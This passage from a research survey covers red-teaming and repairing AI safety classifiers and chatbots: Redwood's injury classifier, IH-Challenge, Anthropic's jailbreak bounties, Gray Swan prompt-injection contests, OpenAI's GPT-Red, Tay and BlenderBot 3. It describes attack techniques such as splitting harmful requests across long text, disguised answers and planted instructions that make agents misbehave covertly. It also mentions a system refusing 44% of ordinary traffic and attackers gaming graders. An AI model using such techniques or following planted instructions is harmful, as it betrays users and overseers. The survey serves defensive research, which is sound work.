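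The guarantee does not improve in this way beyond three rounds. Shirali and colleagues proved that for any number of rounds, and any weighting of the data or the votes, there are cases in which the final vote still gets at least ε²/8 of messages wrong. This is one message in 80,000 if ε is 1%, and one in 3,200 if ε is 5%. Later rounds can undo much of the earlier repairs because each old set of mistakes becomes a smaller part of the training data. By the twentieth round, each part has a weight of 5%, so a classifier with an overall error of 1% could get 20% of the messages in one part wrong.

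This result covers the worst case, so it does not mean that every cycle will stall. To see how often stalling happens, the researchers simulated the process 100 times on a collection of images and 50 times on pairs of sentences, using programs in place of human attackers. On average, the error stayed above zero even after many rounds, although a perfect solution existed. The researchers also proved that a more complicated design, with nine rounds in three groups and a vote within and between groups, reduces the error to a multiple of ε³. But the nine rounds must run one after another, which makes the design slow and hard to organise.

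Disputed labels make the problem worse. Suppose annotators disagree about 10% of messages and label them at random. Any classifier will get about half of these wrong, which is 5% of all messages. If it also gets 1% of all messages wrong elsewhere, five-sixths of the mistakes that attackers find will be disputed messages. More rounds then fill the training data with messages whose labels no classifier can learn. This could realistically happen with offensive language, where annotators can agree less as attacks become subtler.

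The theory carries over only partly to chatbots. A majority vote works for safety classifiers, which choose between two labels, but there is no obvious way to take one on a chatbot's free-form replies. Developers also usually release only the latest model, so the guarantee for a vote does not apply. Real attackers find only some of the mistakes, so the theory's prediction of quick early progress is optimistic. On the other hand, the theory assumes a fixed ε, while developers can switch to a better model between rounds.

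Experiments with people fit the theory loosely. In *Learning from the Worst*, progress stalled after three rounds, but the attackers were also improving, so forgetting may not explain the stall. In the 20-round experiment on ten paragraphs, attack data became more useful than ordinary data only after the early rounds, which suggests that a long cycle can still be worthwhile. Both the theory and that experiment concern progress on a fixed range of material, but a chatbot's users can move on to new material.

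## Retests by persistent, expert and automated attackers

Crowdworkers may find few new failures in a chatbot after several repairs, but that is weak evidence that it can resist attackers with more time, skill, money or computing power. To test repaired systems against such attackers, researchers have given people better tools, offered large rewards, held public contests and trained models to attack.

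### How long it takes to find a failure

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research measured how long people needed to beat a classifier before and after it was repaired. A language model read three sentences of a story and drafted a fourth, and the classifier rejected drafts that it judged to describe an injury to a character. The researchers treated any injury that got past the classifier as if it were a catastrophe. They chose injuries because people can recognise them without special expertise.

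The repair had three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote story extracts that contained an injury but that the classifier passed.
2. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, reworded those extracts, and the researchers kept the versions that still got past the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote extracts with a software tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

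After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the attacks so far. They removed one ordinary extract for each attack they added, so every classifier learned from 166,210 extracts and the later ones had no advantage from a larger training set.

The table shows the average time that contractors needed to find a failure.

| | Original classifier | After three rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|
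| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The repairs roughly doubled the time needed to beat the classifier, but the tool cancelled most of that gain. Contractors with the tool beat the repaired classifier in 26 minutes on average, not much longer than contractors without it needed for the original. If the chance of success is the same in every minute, an attacker who needs *T* minutes on average will find a failure within *t* minutes with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). On that assumption, someone working for an hour with the tool would have a 99% chance of beating the original classifier and a 90% chance of beating the repaired one.

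An ordinary test would not have shown the improvement. Of 100,033 new story extracts, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. An attack success rate might not have shown it either, because contractors who keep going will nearly always succeed against both classifiers. Time to failure includes the time spent on drafts that an attacker abandons, and it roughly indicates how much effort an attack takes.

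Results also depend on who is attacking, so in their main comparison Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor to a classifier every working day, without telling them which one. Contractors could therefore learn a classifier's quirks over several hours, as a persistent user might.

The average time needed to find a failure doesn't measure how serious the failure is. The contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as an injury the text only implied, especially against the repaired classifiers. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they got direct injuries past the classifier, partly because they tried different approaches. The doubling therefore applies to the contractors' usual methods, and serious failures may not have become twice as hard to find. Attacks on the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its weaknesses had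 been there from the start and three rounds of repair had not fixed them.

### Paid workers who refine their attacks

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, ran a more recent live test of whether GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, follows the higher-priority instruction when two conflict. OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Text from outside tools, such as a web page the model has looked up, comes last. For example, if the developer tells the model to keep a PIN secret, it should do so whatever the user says.

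A program wrote the attacks for this repair. The researchers first had a language model create simple tasks, each with a high-priority instruction and a short piece of code to check whether a reply obeyed it. They left out tasks that code could not judge reliably, including requests for harmful information. Training then followed these steps:

1. An attacking model with no safety guardrails writes a lower-priority message that conflicts with the instruction.
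2. It tries the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, sees the result and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries.
3. GPT-5-Mini answers the finished message several times, and the code checks each answer.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the obedient answers more likely.

The attacking model never changed, but its attacks became harder because it was testing them on a defending model that kept improving. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and a refusal counted as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, the defending model's average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

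The researchers hired 127 remote workers in the United States for the human test. About half had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Each worker received ten assignments, each pairing one of three systems with one of 19 types of task, and could refine their attacks as often as they liked. One of the three systems added an output monitor, a second copy of the trained model that checked each reply for violations. If the monitor flagged a reply, the attack counted as a failure.

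The pay gave workers a reason to persist with difficult assignments. On top of basic pay, the researchers put $30 per worker into a prize for each pairing of system and task, and everyone who succeeded split it. With the usual 17 workers, the prize was $510, so six successful attackers would get $85 each and two would get $255 each. Splitting the prize also discouraged workers from sharing methods, which would have made individuals look more capable than they were.

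| System | Assignments | Average attempts per assignment | Assignments in which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with output monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

Training cut the success rate by about two-thirds, far more than chance could plausibly explain. The monitor's extra benefit is less certain. It amounts to about 12 fewer successes, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from slightly below zero to about 9.5 percentage points if the assignments are independent. Workers also made fewer attempts against the monitored system than against the trained model alone, so some of the difference may come from people giving up sooner.

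Guo and colleagues think workers made more attempts on the trained systems because they tried harder. That is probably true, but attempts would have risen anyway, since people who keep failing make more attempts than people who succeed early and stop. The figures do show that the fall in the success rate was not caused by workers giving up after a few tries.

The test favours the trained model in one respect, because the workers' attacks were new but targeted the same types of task that it had trained on. The test is also easier for the model than public use, where one person can publish a method for everyone else to copy, because the workers had little reason to share methods. However, the model also improved on other tests with unfamiliar tasks, including conversations in which human attackers had set instructions against each other. The training modestly reduced the share of comparisons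 in which judges preferred the model's answers to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%, and also lowered a score for how much users would like its style.

Guo and colleagues then kept the repaired model fixed and trained another model to attack it. The attacker's success rate started low but rose steadily throughout training. The workers' 11.7% therefore measures what those people achieved in the time they had, and a stronger attacker could do better. The output monitor had added little in tests on stored attacks, but it slowed the trained attacker considerably. A developer who had tested only on stored attacks might have left it out.

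### Bounties for expert attackers

Guo and colleagues used workers from many fields and did not select them for skill at attacking. Anthropic has looked for more experienced attackers through bounties, which pay outsiders for each serious weakness they report. Sharma, Tong and colleagues began this work in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They protected the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two safety classifiers, one for users' messages and one for the chatbot's replies. They trained the classifiers mainly on examples that language models had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

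Attackers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers focused on universal methods because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to build such a weapon. They chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and 183 of them actively took part. One report could earn up to $15,000. The researchers estimated from usage logs that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours, with a 90% interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400 hours.

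None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. But the system achieved this resistance by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. In the best reports, attackers mostly took advantage of the automated grading, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. The grading may therefore have overstated how much dangerous help they obtained.

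In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the chatbot. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and two combined several narrower methods. Not long before, testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

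Anthropic then raised the top reward to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). The bounty has since become permanent, and accepted participants can submit reports at any time (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*).

### What Anthropic repaired

Further attacks on the classifiers exposed two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across a long, harmless-looking text, so that the classifier for users' messages failed to detect it. They could also get the chatbot to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that the answer made no sense without the question. The classifier for replies did not receive the question, so it could not detect that the answer was harmful.

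Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, repaired both weaknesses with a classifier that reads the question and answer together. Dinan and colleagues had found in 2019 that a classifier could recognise some offensive replies only in the context of the conversation, and expert attackers had now found the same gap in a much stronger system. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation needed by adding a small classifier that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In the final version, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple detector that reads the chatbot's internal activity as it writes.

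People attacked each system through the bounty. In the table, a failure is high-risk if one method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Attack messages | High-risk failures | Failures per 100,000 messages | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
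| With a small classifier as a first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Unlike the 2025 prototype, these systems hardly ever interrupted ordinary users, so the improvement did not come from refusing more. The failure rate roughly halved when the classifier could read the whole exchange. The further fall in the last row is much less certain because it is based on a single failure. At the original system's rate, 198,000 messages would produce 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounty rules between some of the tests.

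The time needed to find a failure follows a similar pattern. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks for the original system, which took 27 hours on average by their own estimates. They found one for the system with a single classifier, after 100 hours. They found none for the final version in about 1,736 hours of testing, although one attacker found its high-risk failure in only 30 hours. Redwood's contractors beat its classifier in less than an hour, but they needed only one bad sentence, whereas Anthropic's attackers had to get detailed answers to a list of questions.

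Even so, a bounty misses some capable attackers. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the version with the small classifier, but expert attackers working outside it found some, with a lot of effort and the help of automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it matters a great deal for interpreting the table. The bounty's result was accurate for its participants, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the system had no universal weakness.

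### Public contests with thousands of attackers

Public contests collect more failures than bounties do, but less serious ones. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a contest in March and April 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute and sponsorship from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models, making about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which succeeded. Prizes totaled $171,800, or less than ten cents per attempt, compared with about $1.50 per attack for Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022.

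The agents had simulated tools and written rules, such as not disclosing another patient's medical records. Attackers could write to an agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. Planted instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct messages in 5.7%. Every model broke its rules in every kind of task it faced. When the researchers replayed 4,700 of the best attacks, most agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 tries, including agents built on models that had not been in the contest.

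The next contest dealt only with planted instructions and set a harder goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers usually had to make an agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

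Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios despite its low attack success rate of 0.5%, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. This does not show that attackers kept finding new weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact copies of an attack, so one good method could count many times with small changes of wording. For some models, successes came faster after an attacker found a widely effective method and reused it.

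A few people had a large effect on the results. The researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models. In each of four groups, a single person had written all the attacks. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Several models could have looked safer in a contest of the same size without that attacker.

Attacks that beat the strongest models were also the most likely to work on other models. The 44 stored attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the stored attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. These results suggest that developers can learn more from a strong model's rare failures than from a weak model's frequent ones. Attackers who beat the best-defended model can probably also use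 the same method on other models.

Attackers in the contest could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, advantages they would rarely have in practice. But each agent received only one planted message, so they could not build up an attack over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

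After the contest, the organisers gave each company the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights. The companies can therefore train their next models on the failures. The British and American government institutes received the full collection.

### GPT-Red: an attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI has used the same contest to compare human attackers with GPT-Red, its automated one. GPT-Red looks mainly for ways to mislead AI agents with planted instructions. The company's researchers trained it by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models practise against one another and all of them improve. One pass of the training works like this:

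1. The program picks a task for an agent, such as answering a question from a set of documents, and a defending model to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as an email or a web page, and a harmful goal, such as sending private data to a stranger.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the draft. It can do this many times before it submits a final version.
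4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider could not reach.
5. The defender meets the final attack in the middle of its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the harmful goal is achieved, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models, and the process starts again.

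The defender's reward depends on finishing the task, so it cannot do well by refusing to work. As the defender learns to resist one method, GPT-Red stops earning rewards for that method and has to find another. In smaller experiments by OpenAI's researchers, defenders improved faster and ended up more robust when the attacker was also learning than when it never changed. This agrees with Wallace and colleagues' finding that attacks on an updated model make better training data, and extends it from ten paragraphs to a wide range of tasks.

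When trained against only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of methods, a problem that PIPETTE's designers tried to solve by rewarding new strategies. Training against many defenders that resisted different attacks taught it to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a major product. No developer had described a larger training run devoted to safety.

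### Comparing GPT-Red with human attackers

To compare automated attackers with human ones, OpenAI's researchers took scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, removed the human-written attacks, and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it couldn't try out an attack first, and clearly better when it could test and revise its drafts. GPT-Red had the highest success rate, well above that of the human attackers.

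GPT-Red is therefore a stronger attacker than the contest's participants in scenarios like these. The comparison is less informative about attackers in general, because the contestants divided their time among 13 models and dozens of scenarios, while GPT-Red could concentrate on one defender at a time and test drafts much faster than a person can. People had also already chosen the scenarios, the harmful goals and the places to insert text, so GPT-Red did not have to. OpenAI's researchers add that people may find situations or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

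GPT-Red has also beaten a working system outside these tests. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, which takes requests from staff, sets prices and orders stock. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the agent, a simulation to practise on and three goals, all of which it achieved. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order.

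### The effect on the defended model

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on attacks from GPT-Red, and had used earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2. The researchers then tested GPT-5.6 in several ways:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Stored attacks by people from the contest | None succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and types of task left out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
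| Direct messages that imitate the model's own reasoning | The model resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first test is the most useful, because GPT-Red could adapt to the new model. GPT-Red's success rate also fell with each version from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so this test shows how well the model resists an attacker it was trained against. An attacker with different methods might succeed more often. GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways, and OpenAI did not test a version trained without GPT-Red, so training on the attacks may not account for the whole improvement.

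The perfect score on human attacks is encouraging because people wrote those attacks independently of GPT-Red. However, these are stored attacks, written months earlier against older models. A fair human counterpart to the first test would let skilled people attack GPT-5.6 live, with as much time as they wanted. The third test shows that the model still has plenty of weaknesses. The researchers trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and in the hardest of these tests nearly half of the attacks still worked.

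GPT-Red also had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns and attempts to get harmful information from a chatbot. The last two are central to most of the human experiments since 2020. The results for GPT-5.6 are therefore much stronger evidence about agents that encounter planted instructions than about chatbots whose users deliberately seek unsafe replies.

### What people still contribute

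People are better than automated attackers at noticing when a test is measuring the wrong thing. An automated attacker learns to produce whatever earns a reward, which may mean exploiting a flaw in the grading. In tests of conflicting instructions, OpenAI's automated attackers often found borderline requests that the checking code marked as violations even though the model had done nothing wrong. Someone has to read such attacks to tell them apart from real failures. When one of the stored human attacks appeared to have beaten GPT-5.6, a person read the reply and found that the automatic grader was wrong.

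Human attackers exploit grading flaws too, as Anthropic's bounty showed, but they can also find faults in parts of a system that nobody meant to test. One participant in that bounty seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues discovered that the classifier had worked correctly, but a software fault had let the chatbot continue for up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier flagged its reply. An attacker who practised only on a copy of the model and classifier would not have encountered this fault.

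People and programs also work well together. Redwood's contractors were faster with a tool that suggested words, and the experts who beat Anthropic's classifiers outside the bounty used automation. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-Red responds well to examples and general advice about which approach to take, so a person can supply an unusual idea and the program can try thousands of variations. The most demanding retest would probably pair a skilled person with a trained attack model, but none of these studies directly compares that pairing with either one alone.

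People also contribute new scenarios, which the contests now produce regularly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI developer Reflection published in November, Gray Swan held its contest on planted instructions six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, so that developers could not succeed just by training on old attacks. Changing the scenarios makes progress harder to measure, since a lower attack success rate may mean that the models have improved or that the new scenarios are harder for attackers. Replaying some old scenarios with new attackers would help to show which explanation is right.

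Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week public bounty in which people attack agents in the software that customers use. Earlier contests used simulated tools and prepared conversations, so they could not test the permissions, filters and other safeguards around a model in a finished product.

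## Observations of chatbots in public use

Attackers in contests and paid experiments had instructions, a set task and usually a reward for success. Members of the public choose their own chatbots, and most are not trying to make them fail. Records of public use can therefore show how common hostile users are, how often they succeed, and what testers missed.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, and expected it to improve by talking to people. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the company had built filters, run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested Tay. Microsoft also ran XiaoIce, a similar chatbot in China with about 40 million users.

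Within 24 hours, a group of users had found a weakness in Tay. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported that Tay would repeat a message if a user told it to, so people could make it post whatever they liked. It was soon posting praise for Hitler and abuse of Jews and feminists. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as first repeating users' messages and then generating inflammatory posts of its own.

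Microsoft took Tay offline, apologised, and promised to bring it back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test. Tay posted about drugs, and Microsoft shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this attack. He described the stress tests as meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience, which is a different aim from making it fail. The attack was also coordinated, and a test in which attackers work separately does not measure the effect of coordination. Lee concluded that developers cannot predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, and need to test with many people, often in public.

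### How often people abuse chatbots

De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, analysed the public's conversations with Jabberwacky, which had won the 2005 Loebner Prize for human-like chatbots. They classed 10% of the word stems (words without their endings) as abusive, and found that about 11% of the sample dealt with hard-core sex. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) cites this paper and work from 2005 for the common estimate that one conversation in ten with a chatbot contains abuse, although the 10% in the 2008 paper is a share of word stems rather than conversations.

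Times Higher Education reported the first figure as a share of the words people used. If that is right, well over a tenth of the conversations probably contained some abuse, since few conversations consist entirely of abuse. Dinan and colleagues also cite a 2018 estimate that 5% to 30% of users' messages to chatbots are abusive.

People seem to be ruder to chatbots than to one another. In *A comparison between human–human online conversations and human–chatbot conversations*, Hill, Ford and Farreras (2015) compared 100 instant-messaging conversations between people with 100 exchanges with the chatbot Cleverbot, and found much more profanity in the Cleverbot exchanges. The sample was small and people visited Cleverbot largely out of curiosity, so the rates may not apply to someone using a chatbot for work.

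### The same chatbots with polite, ordinary and hostile input

Rates of abuse matter because a chatbot's replies depend heavily on what users write. Dinan and colleagues tested five chatbots on four sets of 180 inputs: friendly small talk by crowdworkers, ordinary tweets, offensive messages from the 2019 study of classifiers, and attacks from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. They then checked each reply automatically with a list of offensive words, a safety classifier from the 2019 study, and Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier.

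The table shows the percentage of replies that at least one tool flagged. The last row is for BlenderBot 3, a later chatbot from Meta, Facebook's parent company. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) gave it the same test without its filters.

| Chatbot | Small talk | Ordinary tweets | Offensive messages | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, small | 1.1% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 19.4% |
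| BlenderBot, large | 2.8% | 15.0% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| DialoGPT | 8.9% | 13.3% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.8% | 11.1% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Kuki | 6.1% | 9.4% | 26.7% | 9.4% |
| BlenderBot 3 | 1.1% | 4.4% | 21.7% | 27.8% |

The large BlenderBot had five replies flagged in small talk and 27 in response to ordinary tweets. Crowdworkers' small talk is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot will respond even to users who mean no harm. BlenderBot 3 did better than the older chatbots on ordinary tweets but worse than most of them on attacks. This comparison is rough because Shuster and colleagues also retested the older BlenderBot and got 16.1% on attacks instead of 23.3%.

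Four of the five older chatbots appear safer under attack than with openly offensive users, but this is probably misleading because the attacks use subtler language, which the chatbots may not have understood and the tools often miss. On 500 labelled messages from the same attack dataset, the safety classifier caught 49% of the unsafe ones, Perspective 35% and the word list 7%. In the 2020 experiments, human judges rejected 45% of the large BlenderBot's replies to these attacks, about twice the share the tools flagged.

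Kuki, which works mainly from hand-written rules, shared a weakness with Tay. The Kuki replies that all three tools flagged often repeated the user's offensive words.

### BlenderBot 3 in public

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. The developers of this two-stage system had trained its safety classifier on much the same data as the best classifier from the 2020 experiments, including the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations. They added a list of forbidden words and prepared answers for topics such as self-harm and COVID. Users had to promise not to provoke offensive replies on purpose.

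Users of Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) could mark a reply as rude or inappropriate. In the first results, they flagged 0.16% of 9,197 replies from the largest version (about 15) and 0.04% of 15,088 from a much smaller one (about 6). A few days after the launch, Meta AI reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 replies.

By then, a news article, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022), had already described replies that repeated antisemitic stereotypes and claimed that Donald Trump was still president. Such reports are compatible with the low rate, since 0.11% of 260,000 is nearly 300 replies and a single screenshot is enough for a news story. The claim about Trump is also a kind of failure that the safeguards did not target, because a classifier trained to recognise offensive language is unlikely to flag a false statement about an election.

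Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies painful to see but defended public demonstrations as necessary to build better chatbots, according to ABC 17 News' *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*.

### What users did not report

A later study shows that the flags reveal little. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from BlenderBot 3's first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. They also asked three crowdworkers to judge each message in a sample.

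| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Users' messages that crowdworkers judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Chatbot's replies that crowdworkers judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Chatbot's replies that users flagged as inappropriate | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The crowdworkers judged that the chatbot failed four times as often in adversarial conversations as in other conversations, but users flagged the same share of replies in both. Users who try to get an offensive reply have no obvious reason to flag it. A developer who relied on flags would have concluded that hostile users had no effect on how often the chatbot failed.

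Users also left most inappropriate replies unflagged. Crowdworkers judged 1.1% of all replies inappropriate, which would be about 30,000 of the 2.76 million. Users flagged about 2,800 replies, and crowdworkers considered 46% of the flagged replies they checked to be good. Users therefore flagged at most about 5% of the inappropriate replies.

Adversarial conversations made up 26% of the total and produced about 62% of the inappropriate replies. The rest came from standard conversations, which an exercise with only hostile attackers would not examine. However, the classifier that separated the two groups looks for offensive language, so it would count someone who attacked the chatbot with polite questions as a standard user and someone who merely swore a lot as adversarial.

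Hostile members of the public seem to have been much less successful than paid attackers. Crowdworkers in the 2020 experiments drew unsafe replies about 24% of the time across ten chatbots, and 9.9% of the time from one with a good filter. In adversarial conversations with the public, BlenderBot 3 gave inappropriate replies 2.4% of the time. The chatbots and labelling rules differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it makes sense that people paid to find failures find more of them. If failures were independent, even a 2.4% rate would mean at least one inappropriate reply in about 28% of these conversations, which had about 13 replies each.

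### Using public conversations for repair

Xu and colleagues found that BlenderBot 3's safety classifier had an F1 of 51.4% on messages from public use, compared with 80.5% on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations and 93.6% on ordinary offensive messages by crowdworkers. They attributed the drop to differences between crowdworkers and the public, but this explanation is incomplete. The same classifier had been screening the chatbot's replies, so any unsafe reply that reached a user had already got past it, much like the stored attacks on which the 2019 classifiers scored zero by design.

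Retraining on the public messages raised F1 on such messages to 98.4% but lowered it on the 2019 attacks from 86.2% to 78.7%, so data from the public did not replace data from paid attackers.

The researchers also retrained a smaller version of the chatbot to change the subject in unsafe conversations. On the most hostile stored conversations, its share of safe replies rose from 64.2% to over 99%. When they used one fixed reply to change the subject, the chatbot gave it far too often, and the share of its replies that an automatic judge rated good fell to 39.7%. They mostly fixed this by varying the reply and adding safe conversations in which changing the subject counted as a mistake. The share of good replies then reached 90.4%, with almost no loss of safety on the stored conversations.

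### Users who give false feedback

Public users can supply labels as well as conversations, but some deliberately give false labels. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested how much damage false labels do and how developers can limit it. They assigned correctly labelled messages from the 2019 study to imaginary users, about ten messages each. "Helpers" labelled their messages correctly, while "trolls" gave false labels.

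A classifier trained on 200 messages from helpers had an error rate of 4%, averaged over safe and unsafe messages. When half the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, the error rate rose to 31%. The most effective defence relied on the fact that a troll usually lies more than once:

1. Divide the training messages into several parts. For each part, train a classifier on the other parts and use it to predict the labels.
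2. Compare the predictions with each user's labels. If a user disagrees with the predictions too often, discard everything from that user.
3. Discard any remaining message whose label disagrees with the prediction.
4. Train the final classifier on what is left.

This reduced the error rate to 12%, compared with 19% for a method that judged each message separately and 8% for perfect removal of the trolls' data.

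A gentler version gives every message a trust score:

score = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other labels)

Trust in a label is the probability that the classifier assigns to it. Suppose a user labels a message safe and the classifier assigns that label a probability of 60%. With α set to 0.5, the score gives equal weight to trust in this label and average trust in the user's other labels. If that average is 0.9, the score is 0.75. If it is 0.2, the score is 0.4, and a developer with a cutoff of 0.5 would discard the message. This version had an error rate of 15%.

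None of the methods helped against trolls who wrote only subtle unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. The error rate was 21% with no defence and 28% with the method that had otherwise worked best. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the classifier used for checking had learned from the false labels. This is a serious gap for a build-break-fix cycle, because these messages are attack data with the wrong label.

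The experiment used very little training data and a very high share of trolls. Ju and colleagues also tried the gentler method on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3. Considering a user's other messages again made bad ones easier to spot. That test involved no user labels, so it provides little evidence about false feedback.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that deliberate lying was a smaller problem in practice. They trained a model to predict whether people would consider a reply good. With 94,428 reactions from the public, it was right 80.7% of the time, and removing suspicious users raised this only to 82%. With only 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers, it was right 88.8% of the time. Careless or idiosyncratic feedback may therefore have done more harm than trolls.

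### Deliberate misuse of current chatbots

Offensive language is now a small part of what developers worry about. AI companies also look for users who want help with crimes, and publish some of what they find. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched misuse of Anthropic's Claude models to a standard catalogue of cyberattackers' methods. They drew on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity, over a period that began in March 2025. They concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they orchestrate an attack rather than by their technical skill.

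Anthropic used the findings to update its classifiers and extend its other detectors. The cycle is the same as in the crowdworker experiments, except that real offenders supply the attacks. But 832 is a count of people who were caught, with no total to compare it with, so it doesn't measure the share of users who attempt misuse or the share who succeed.

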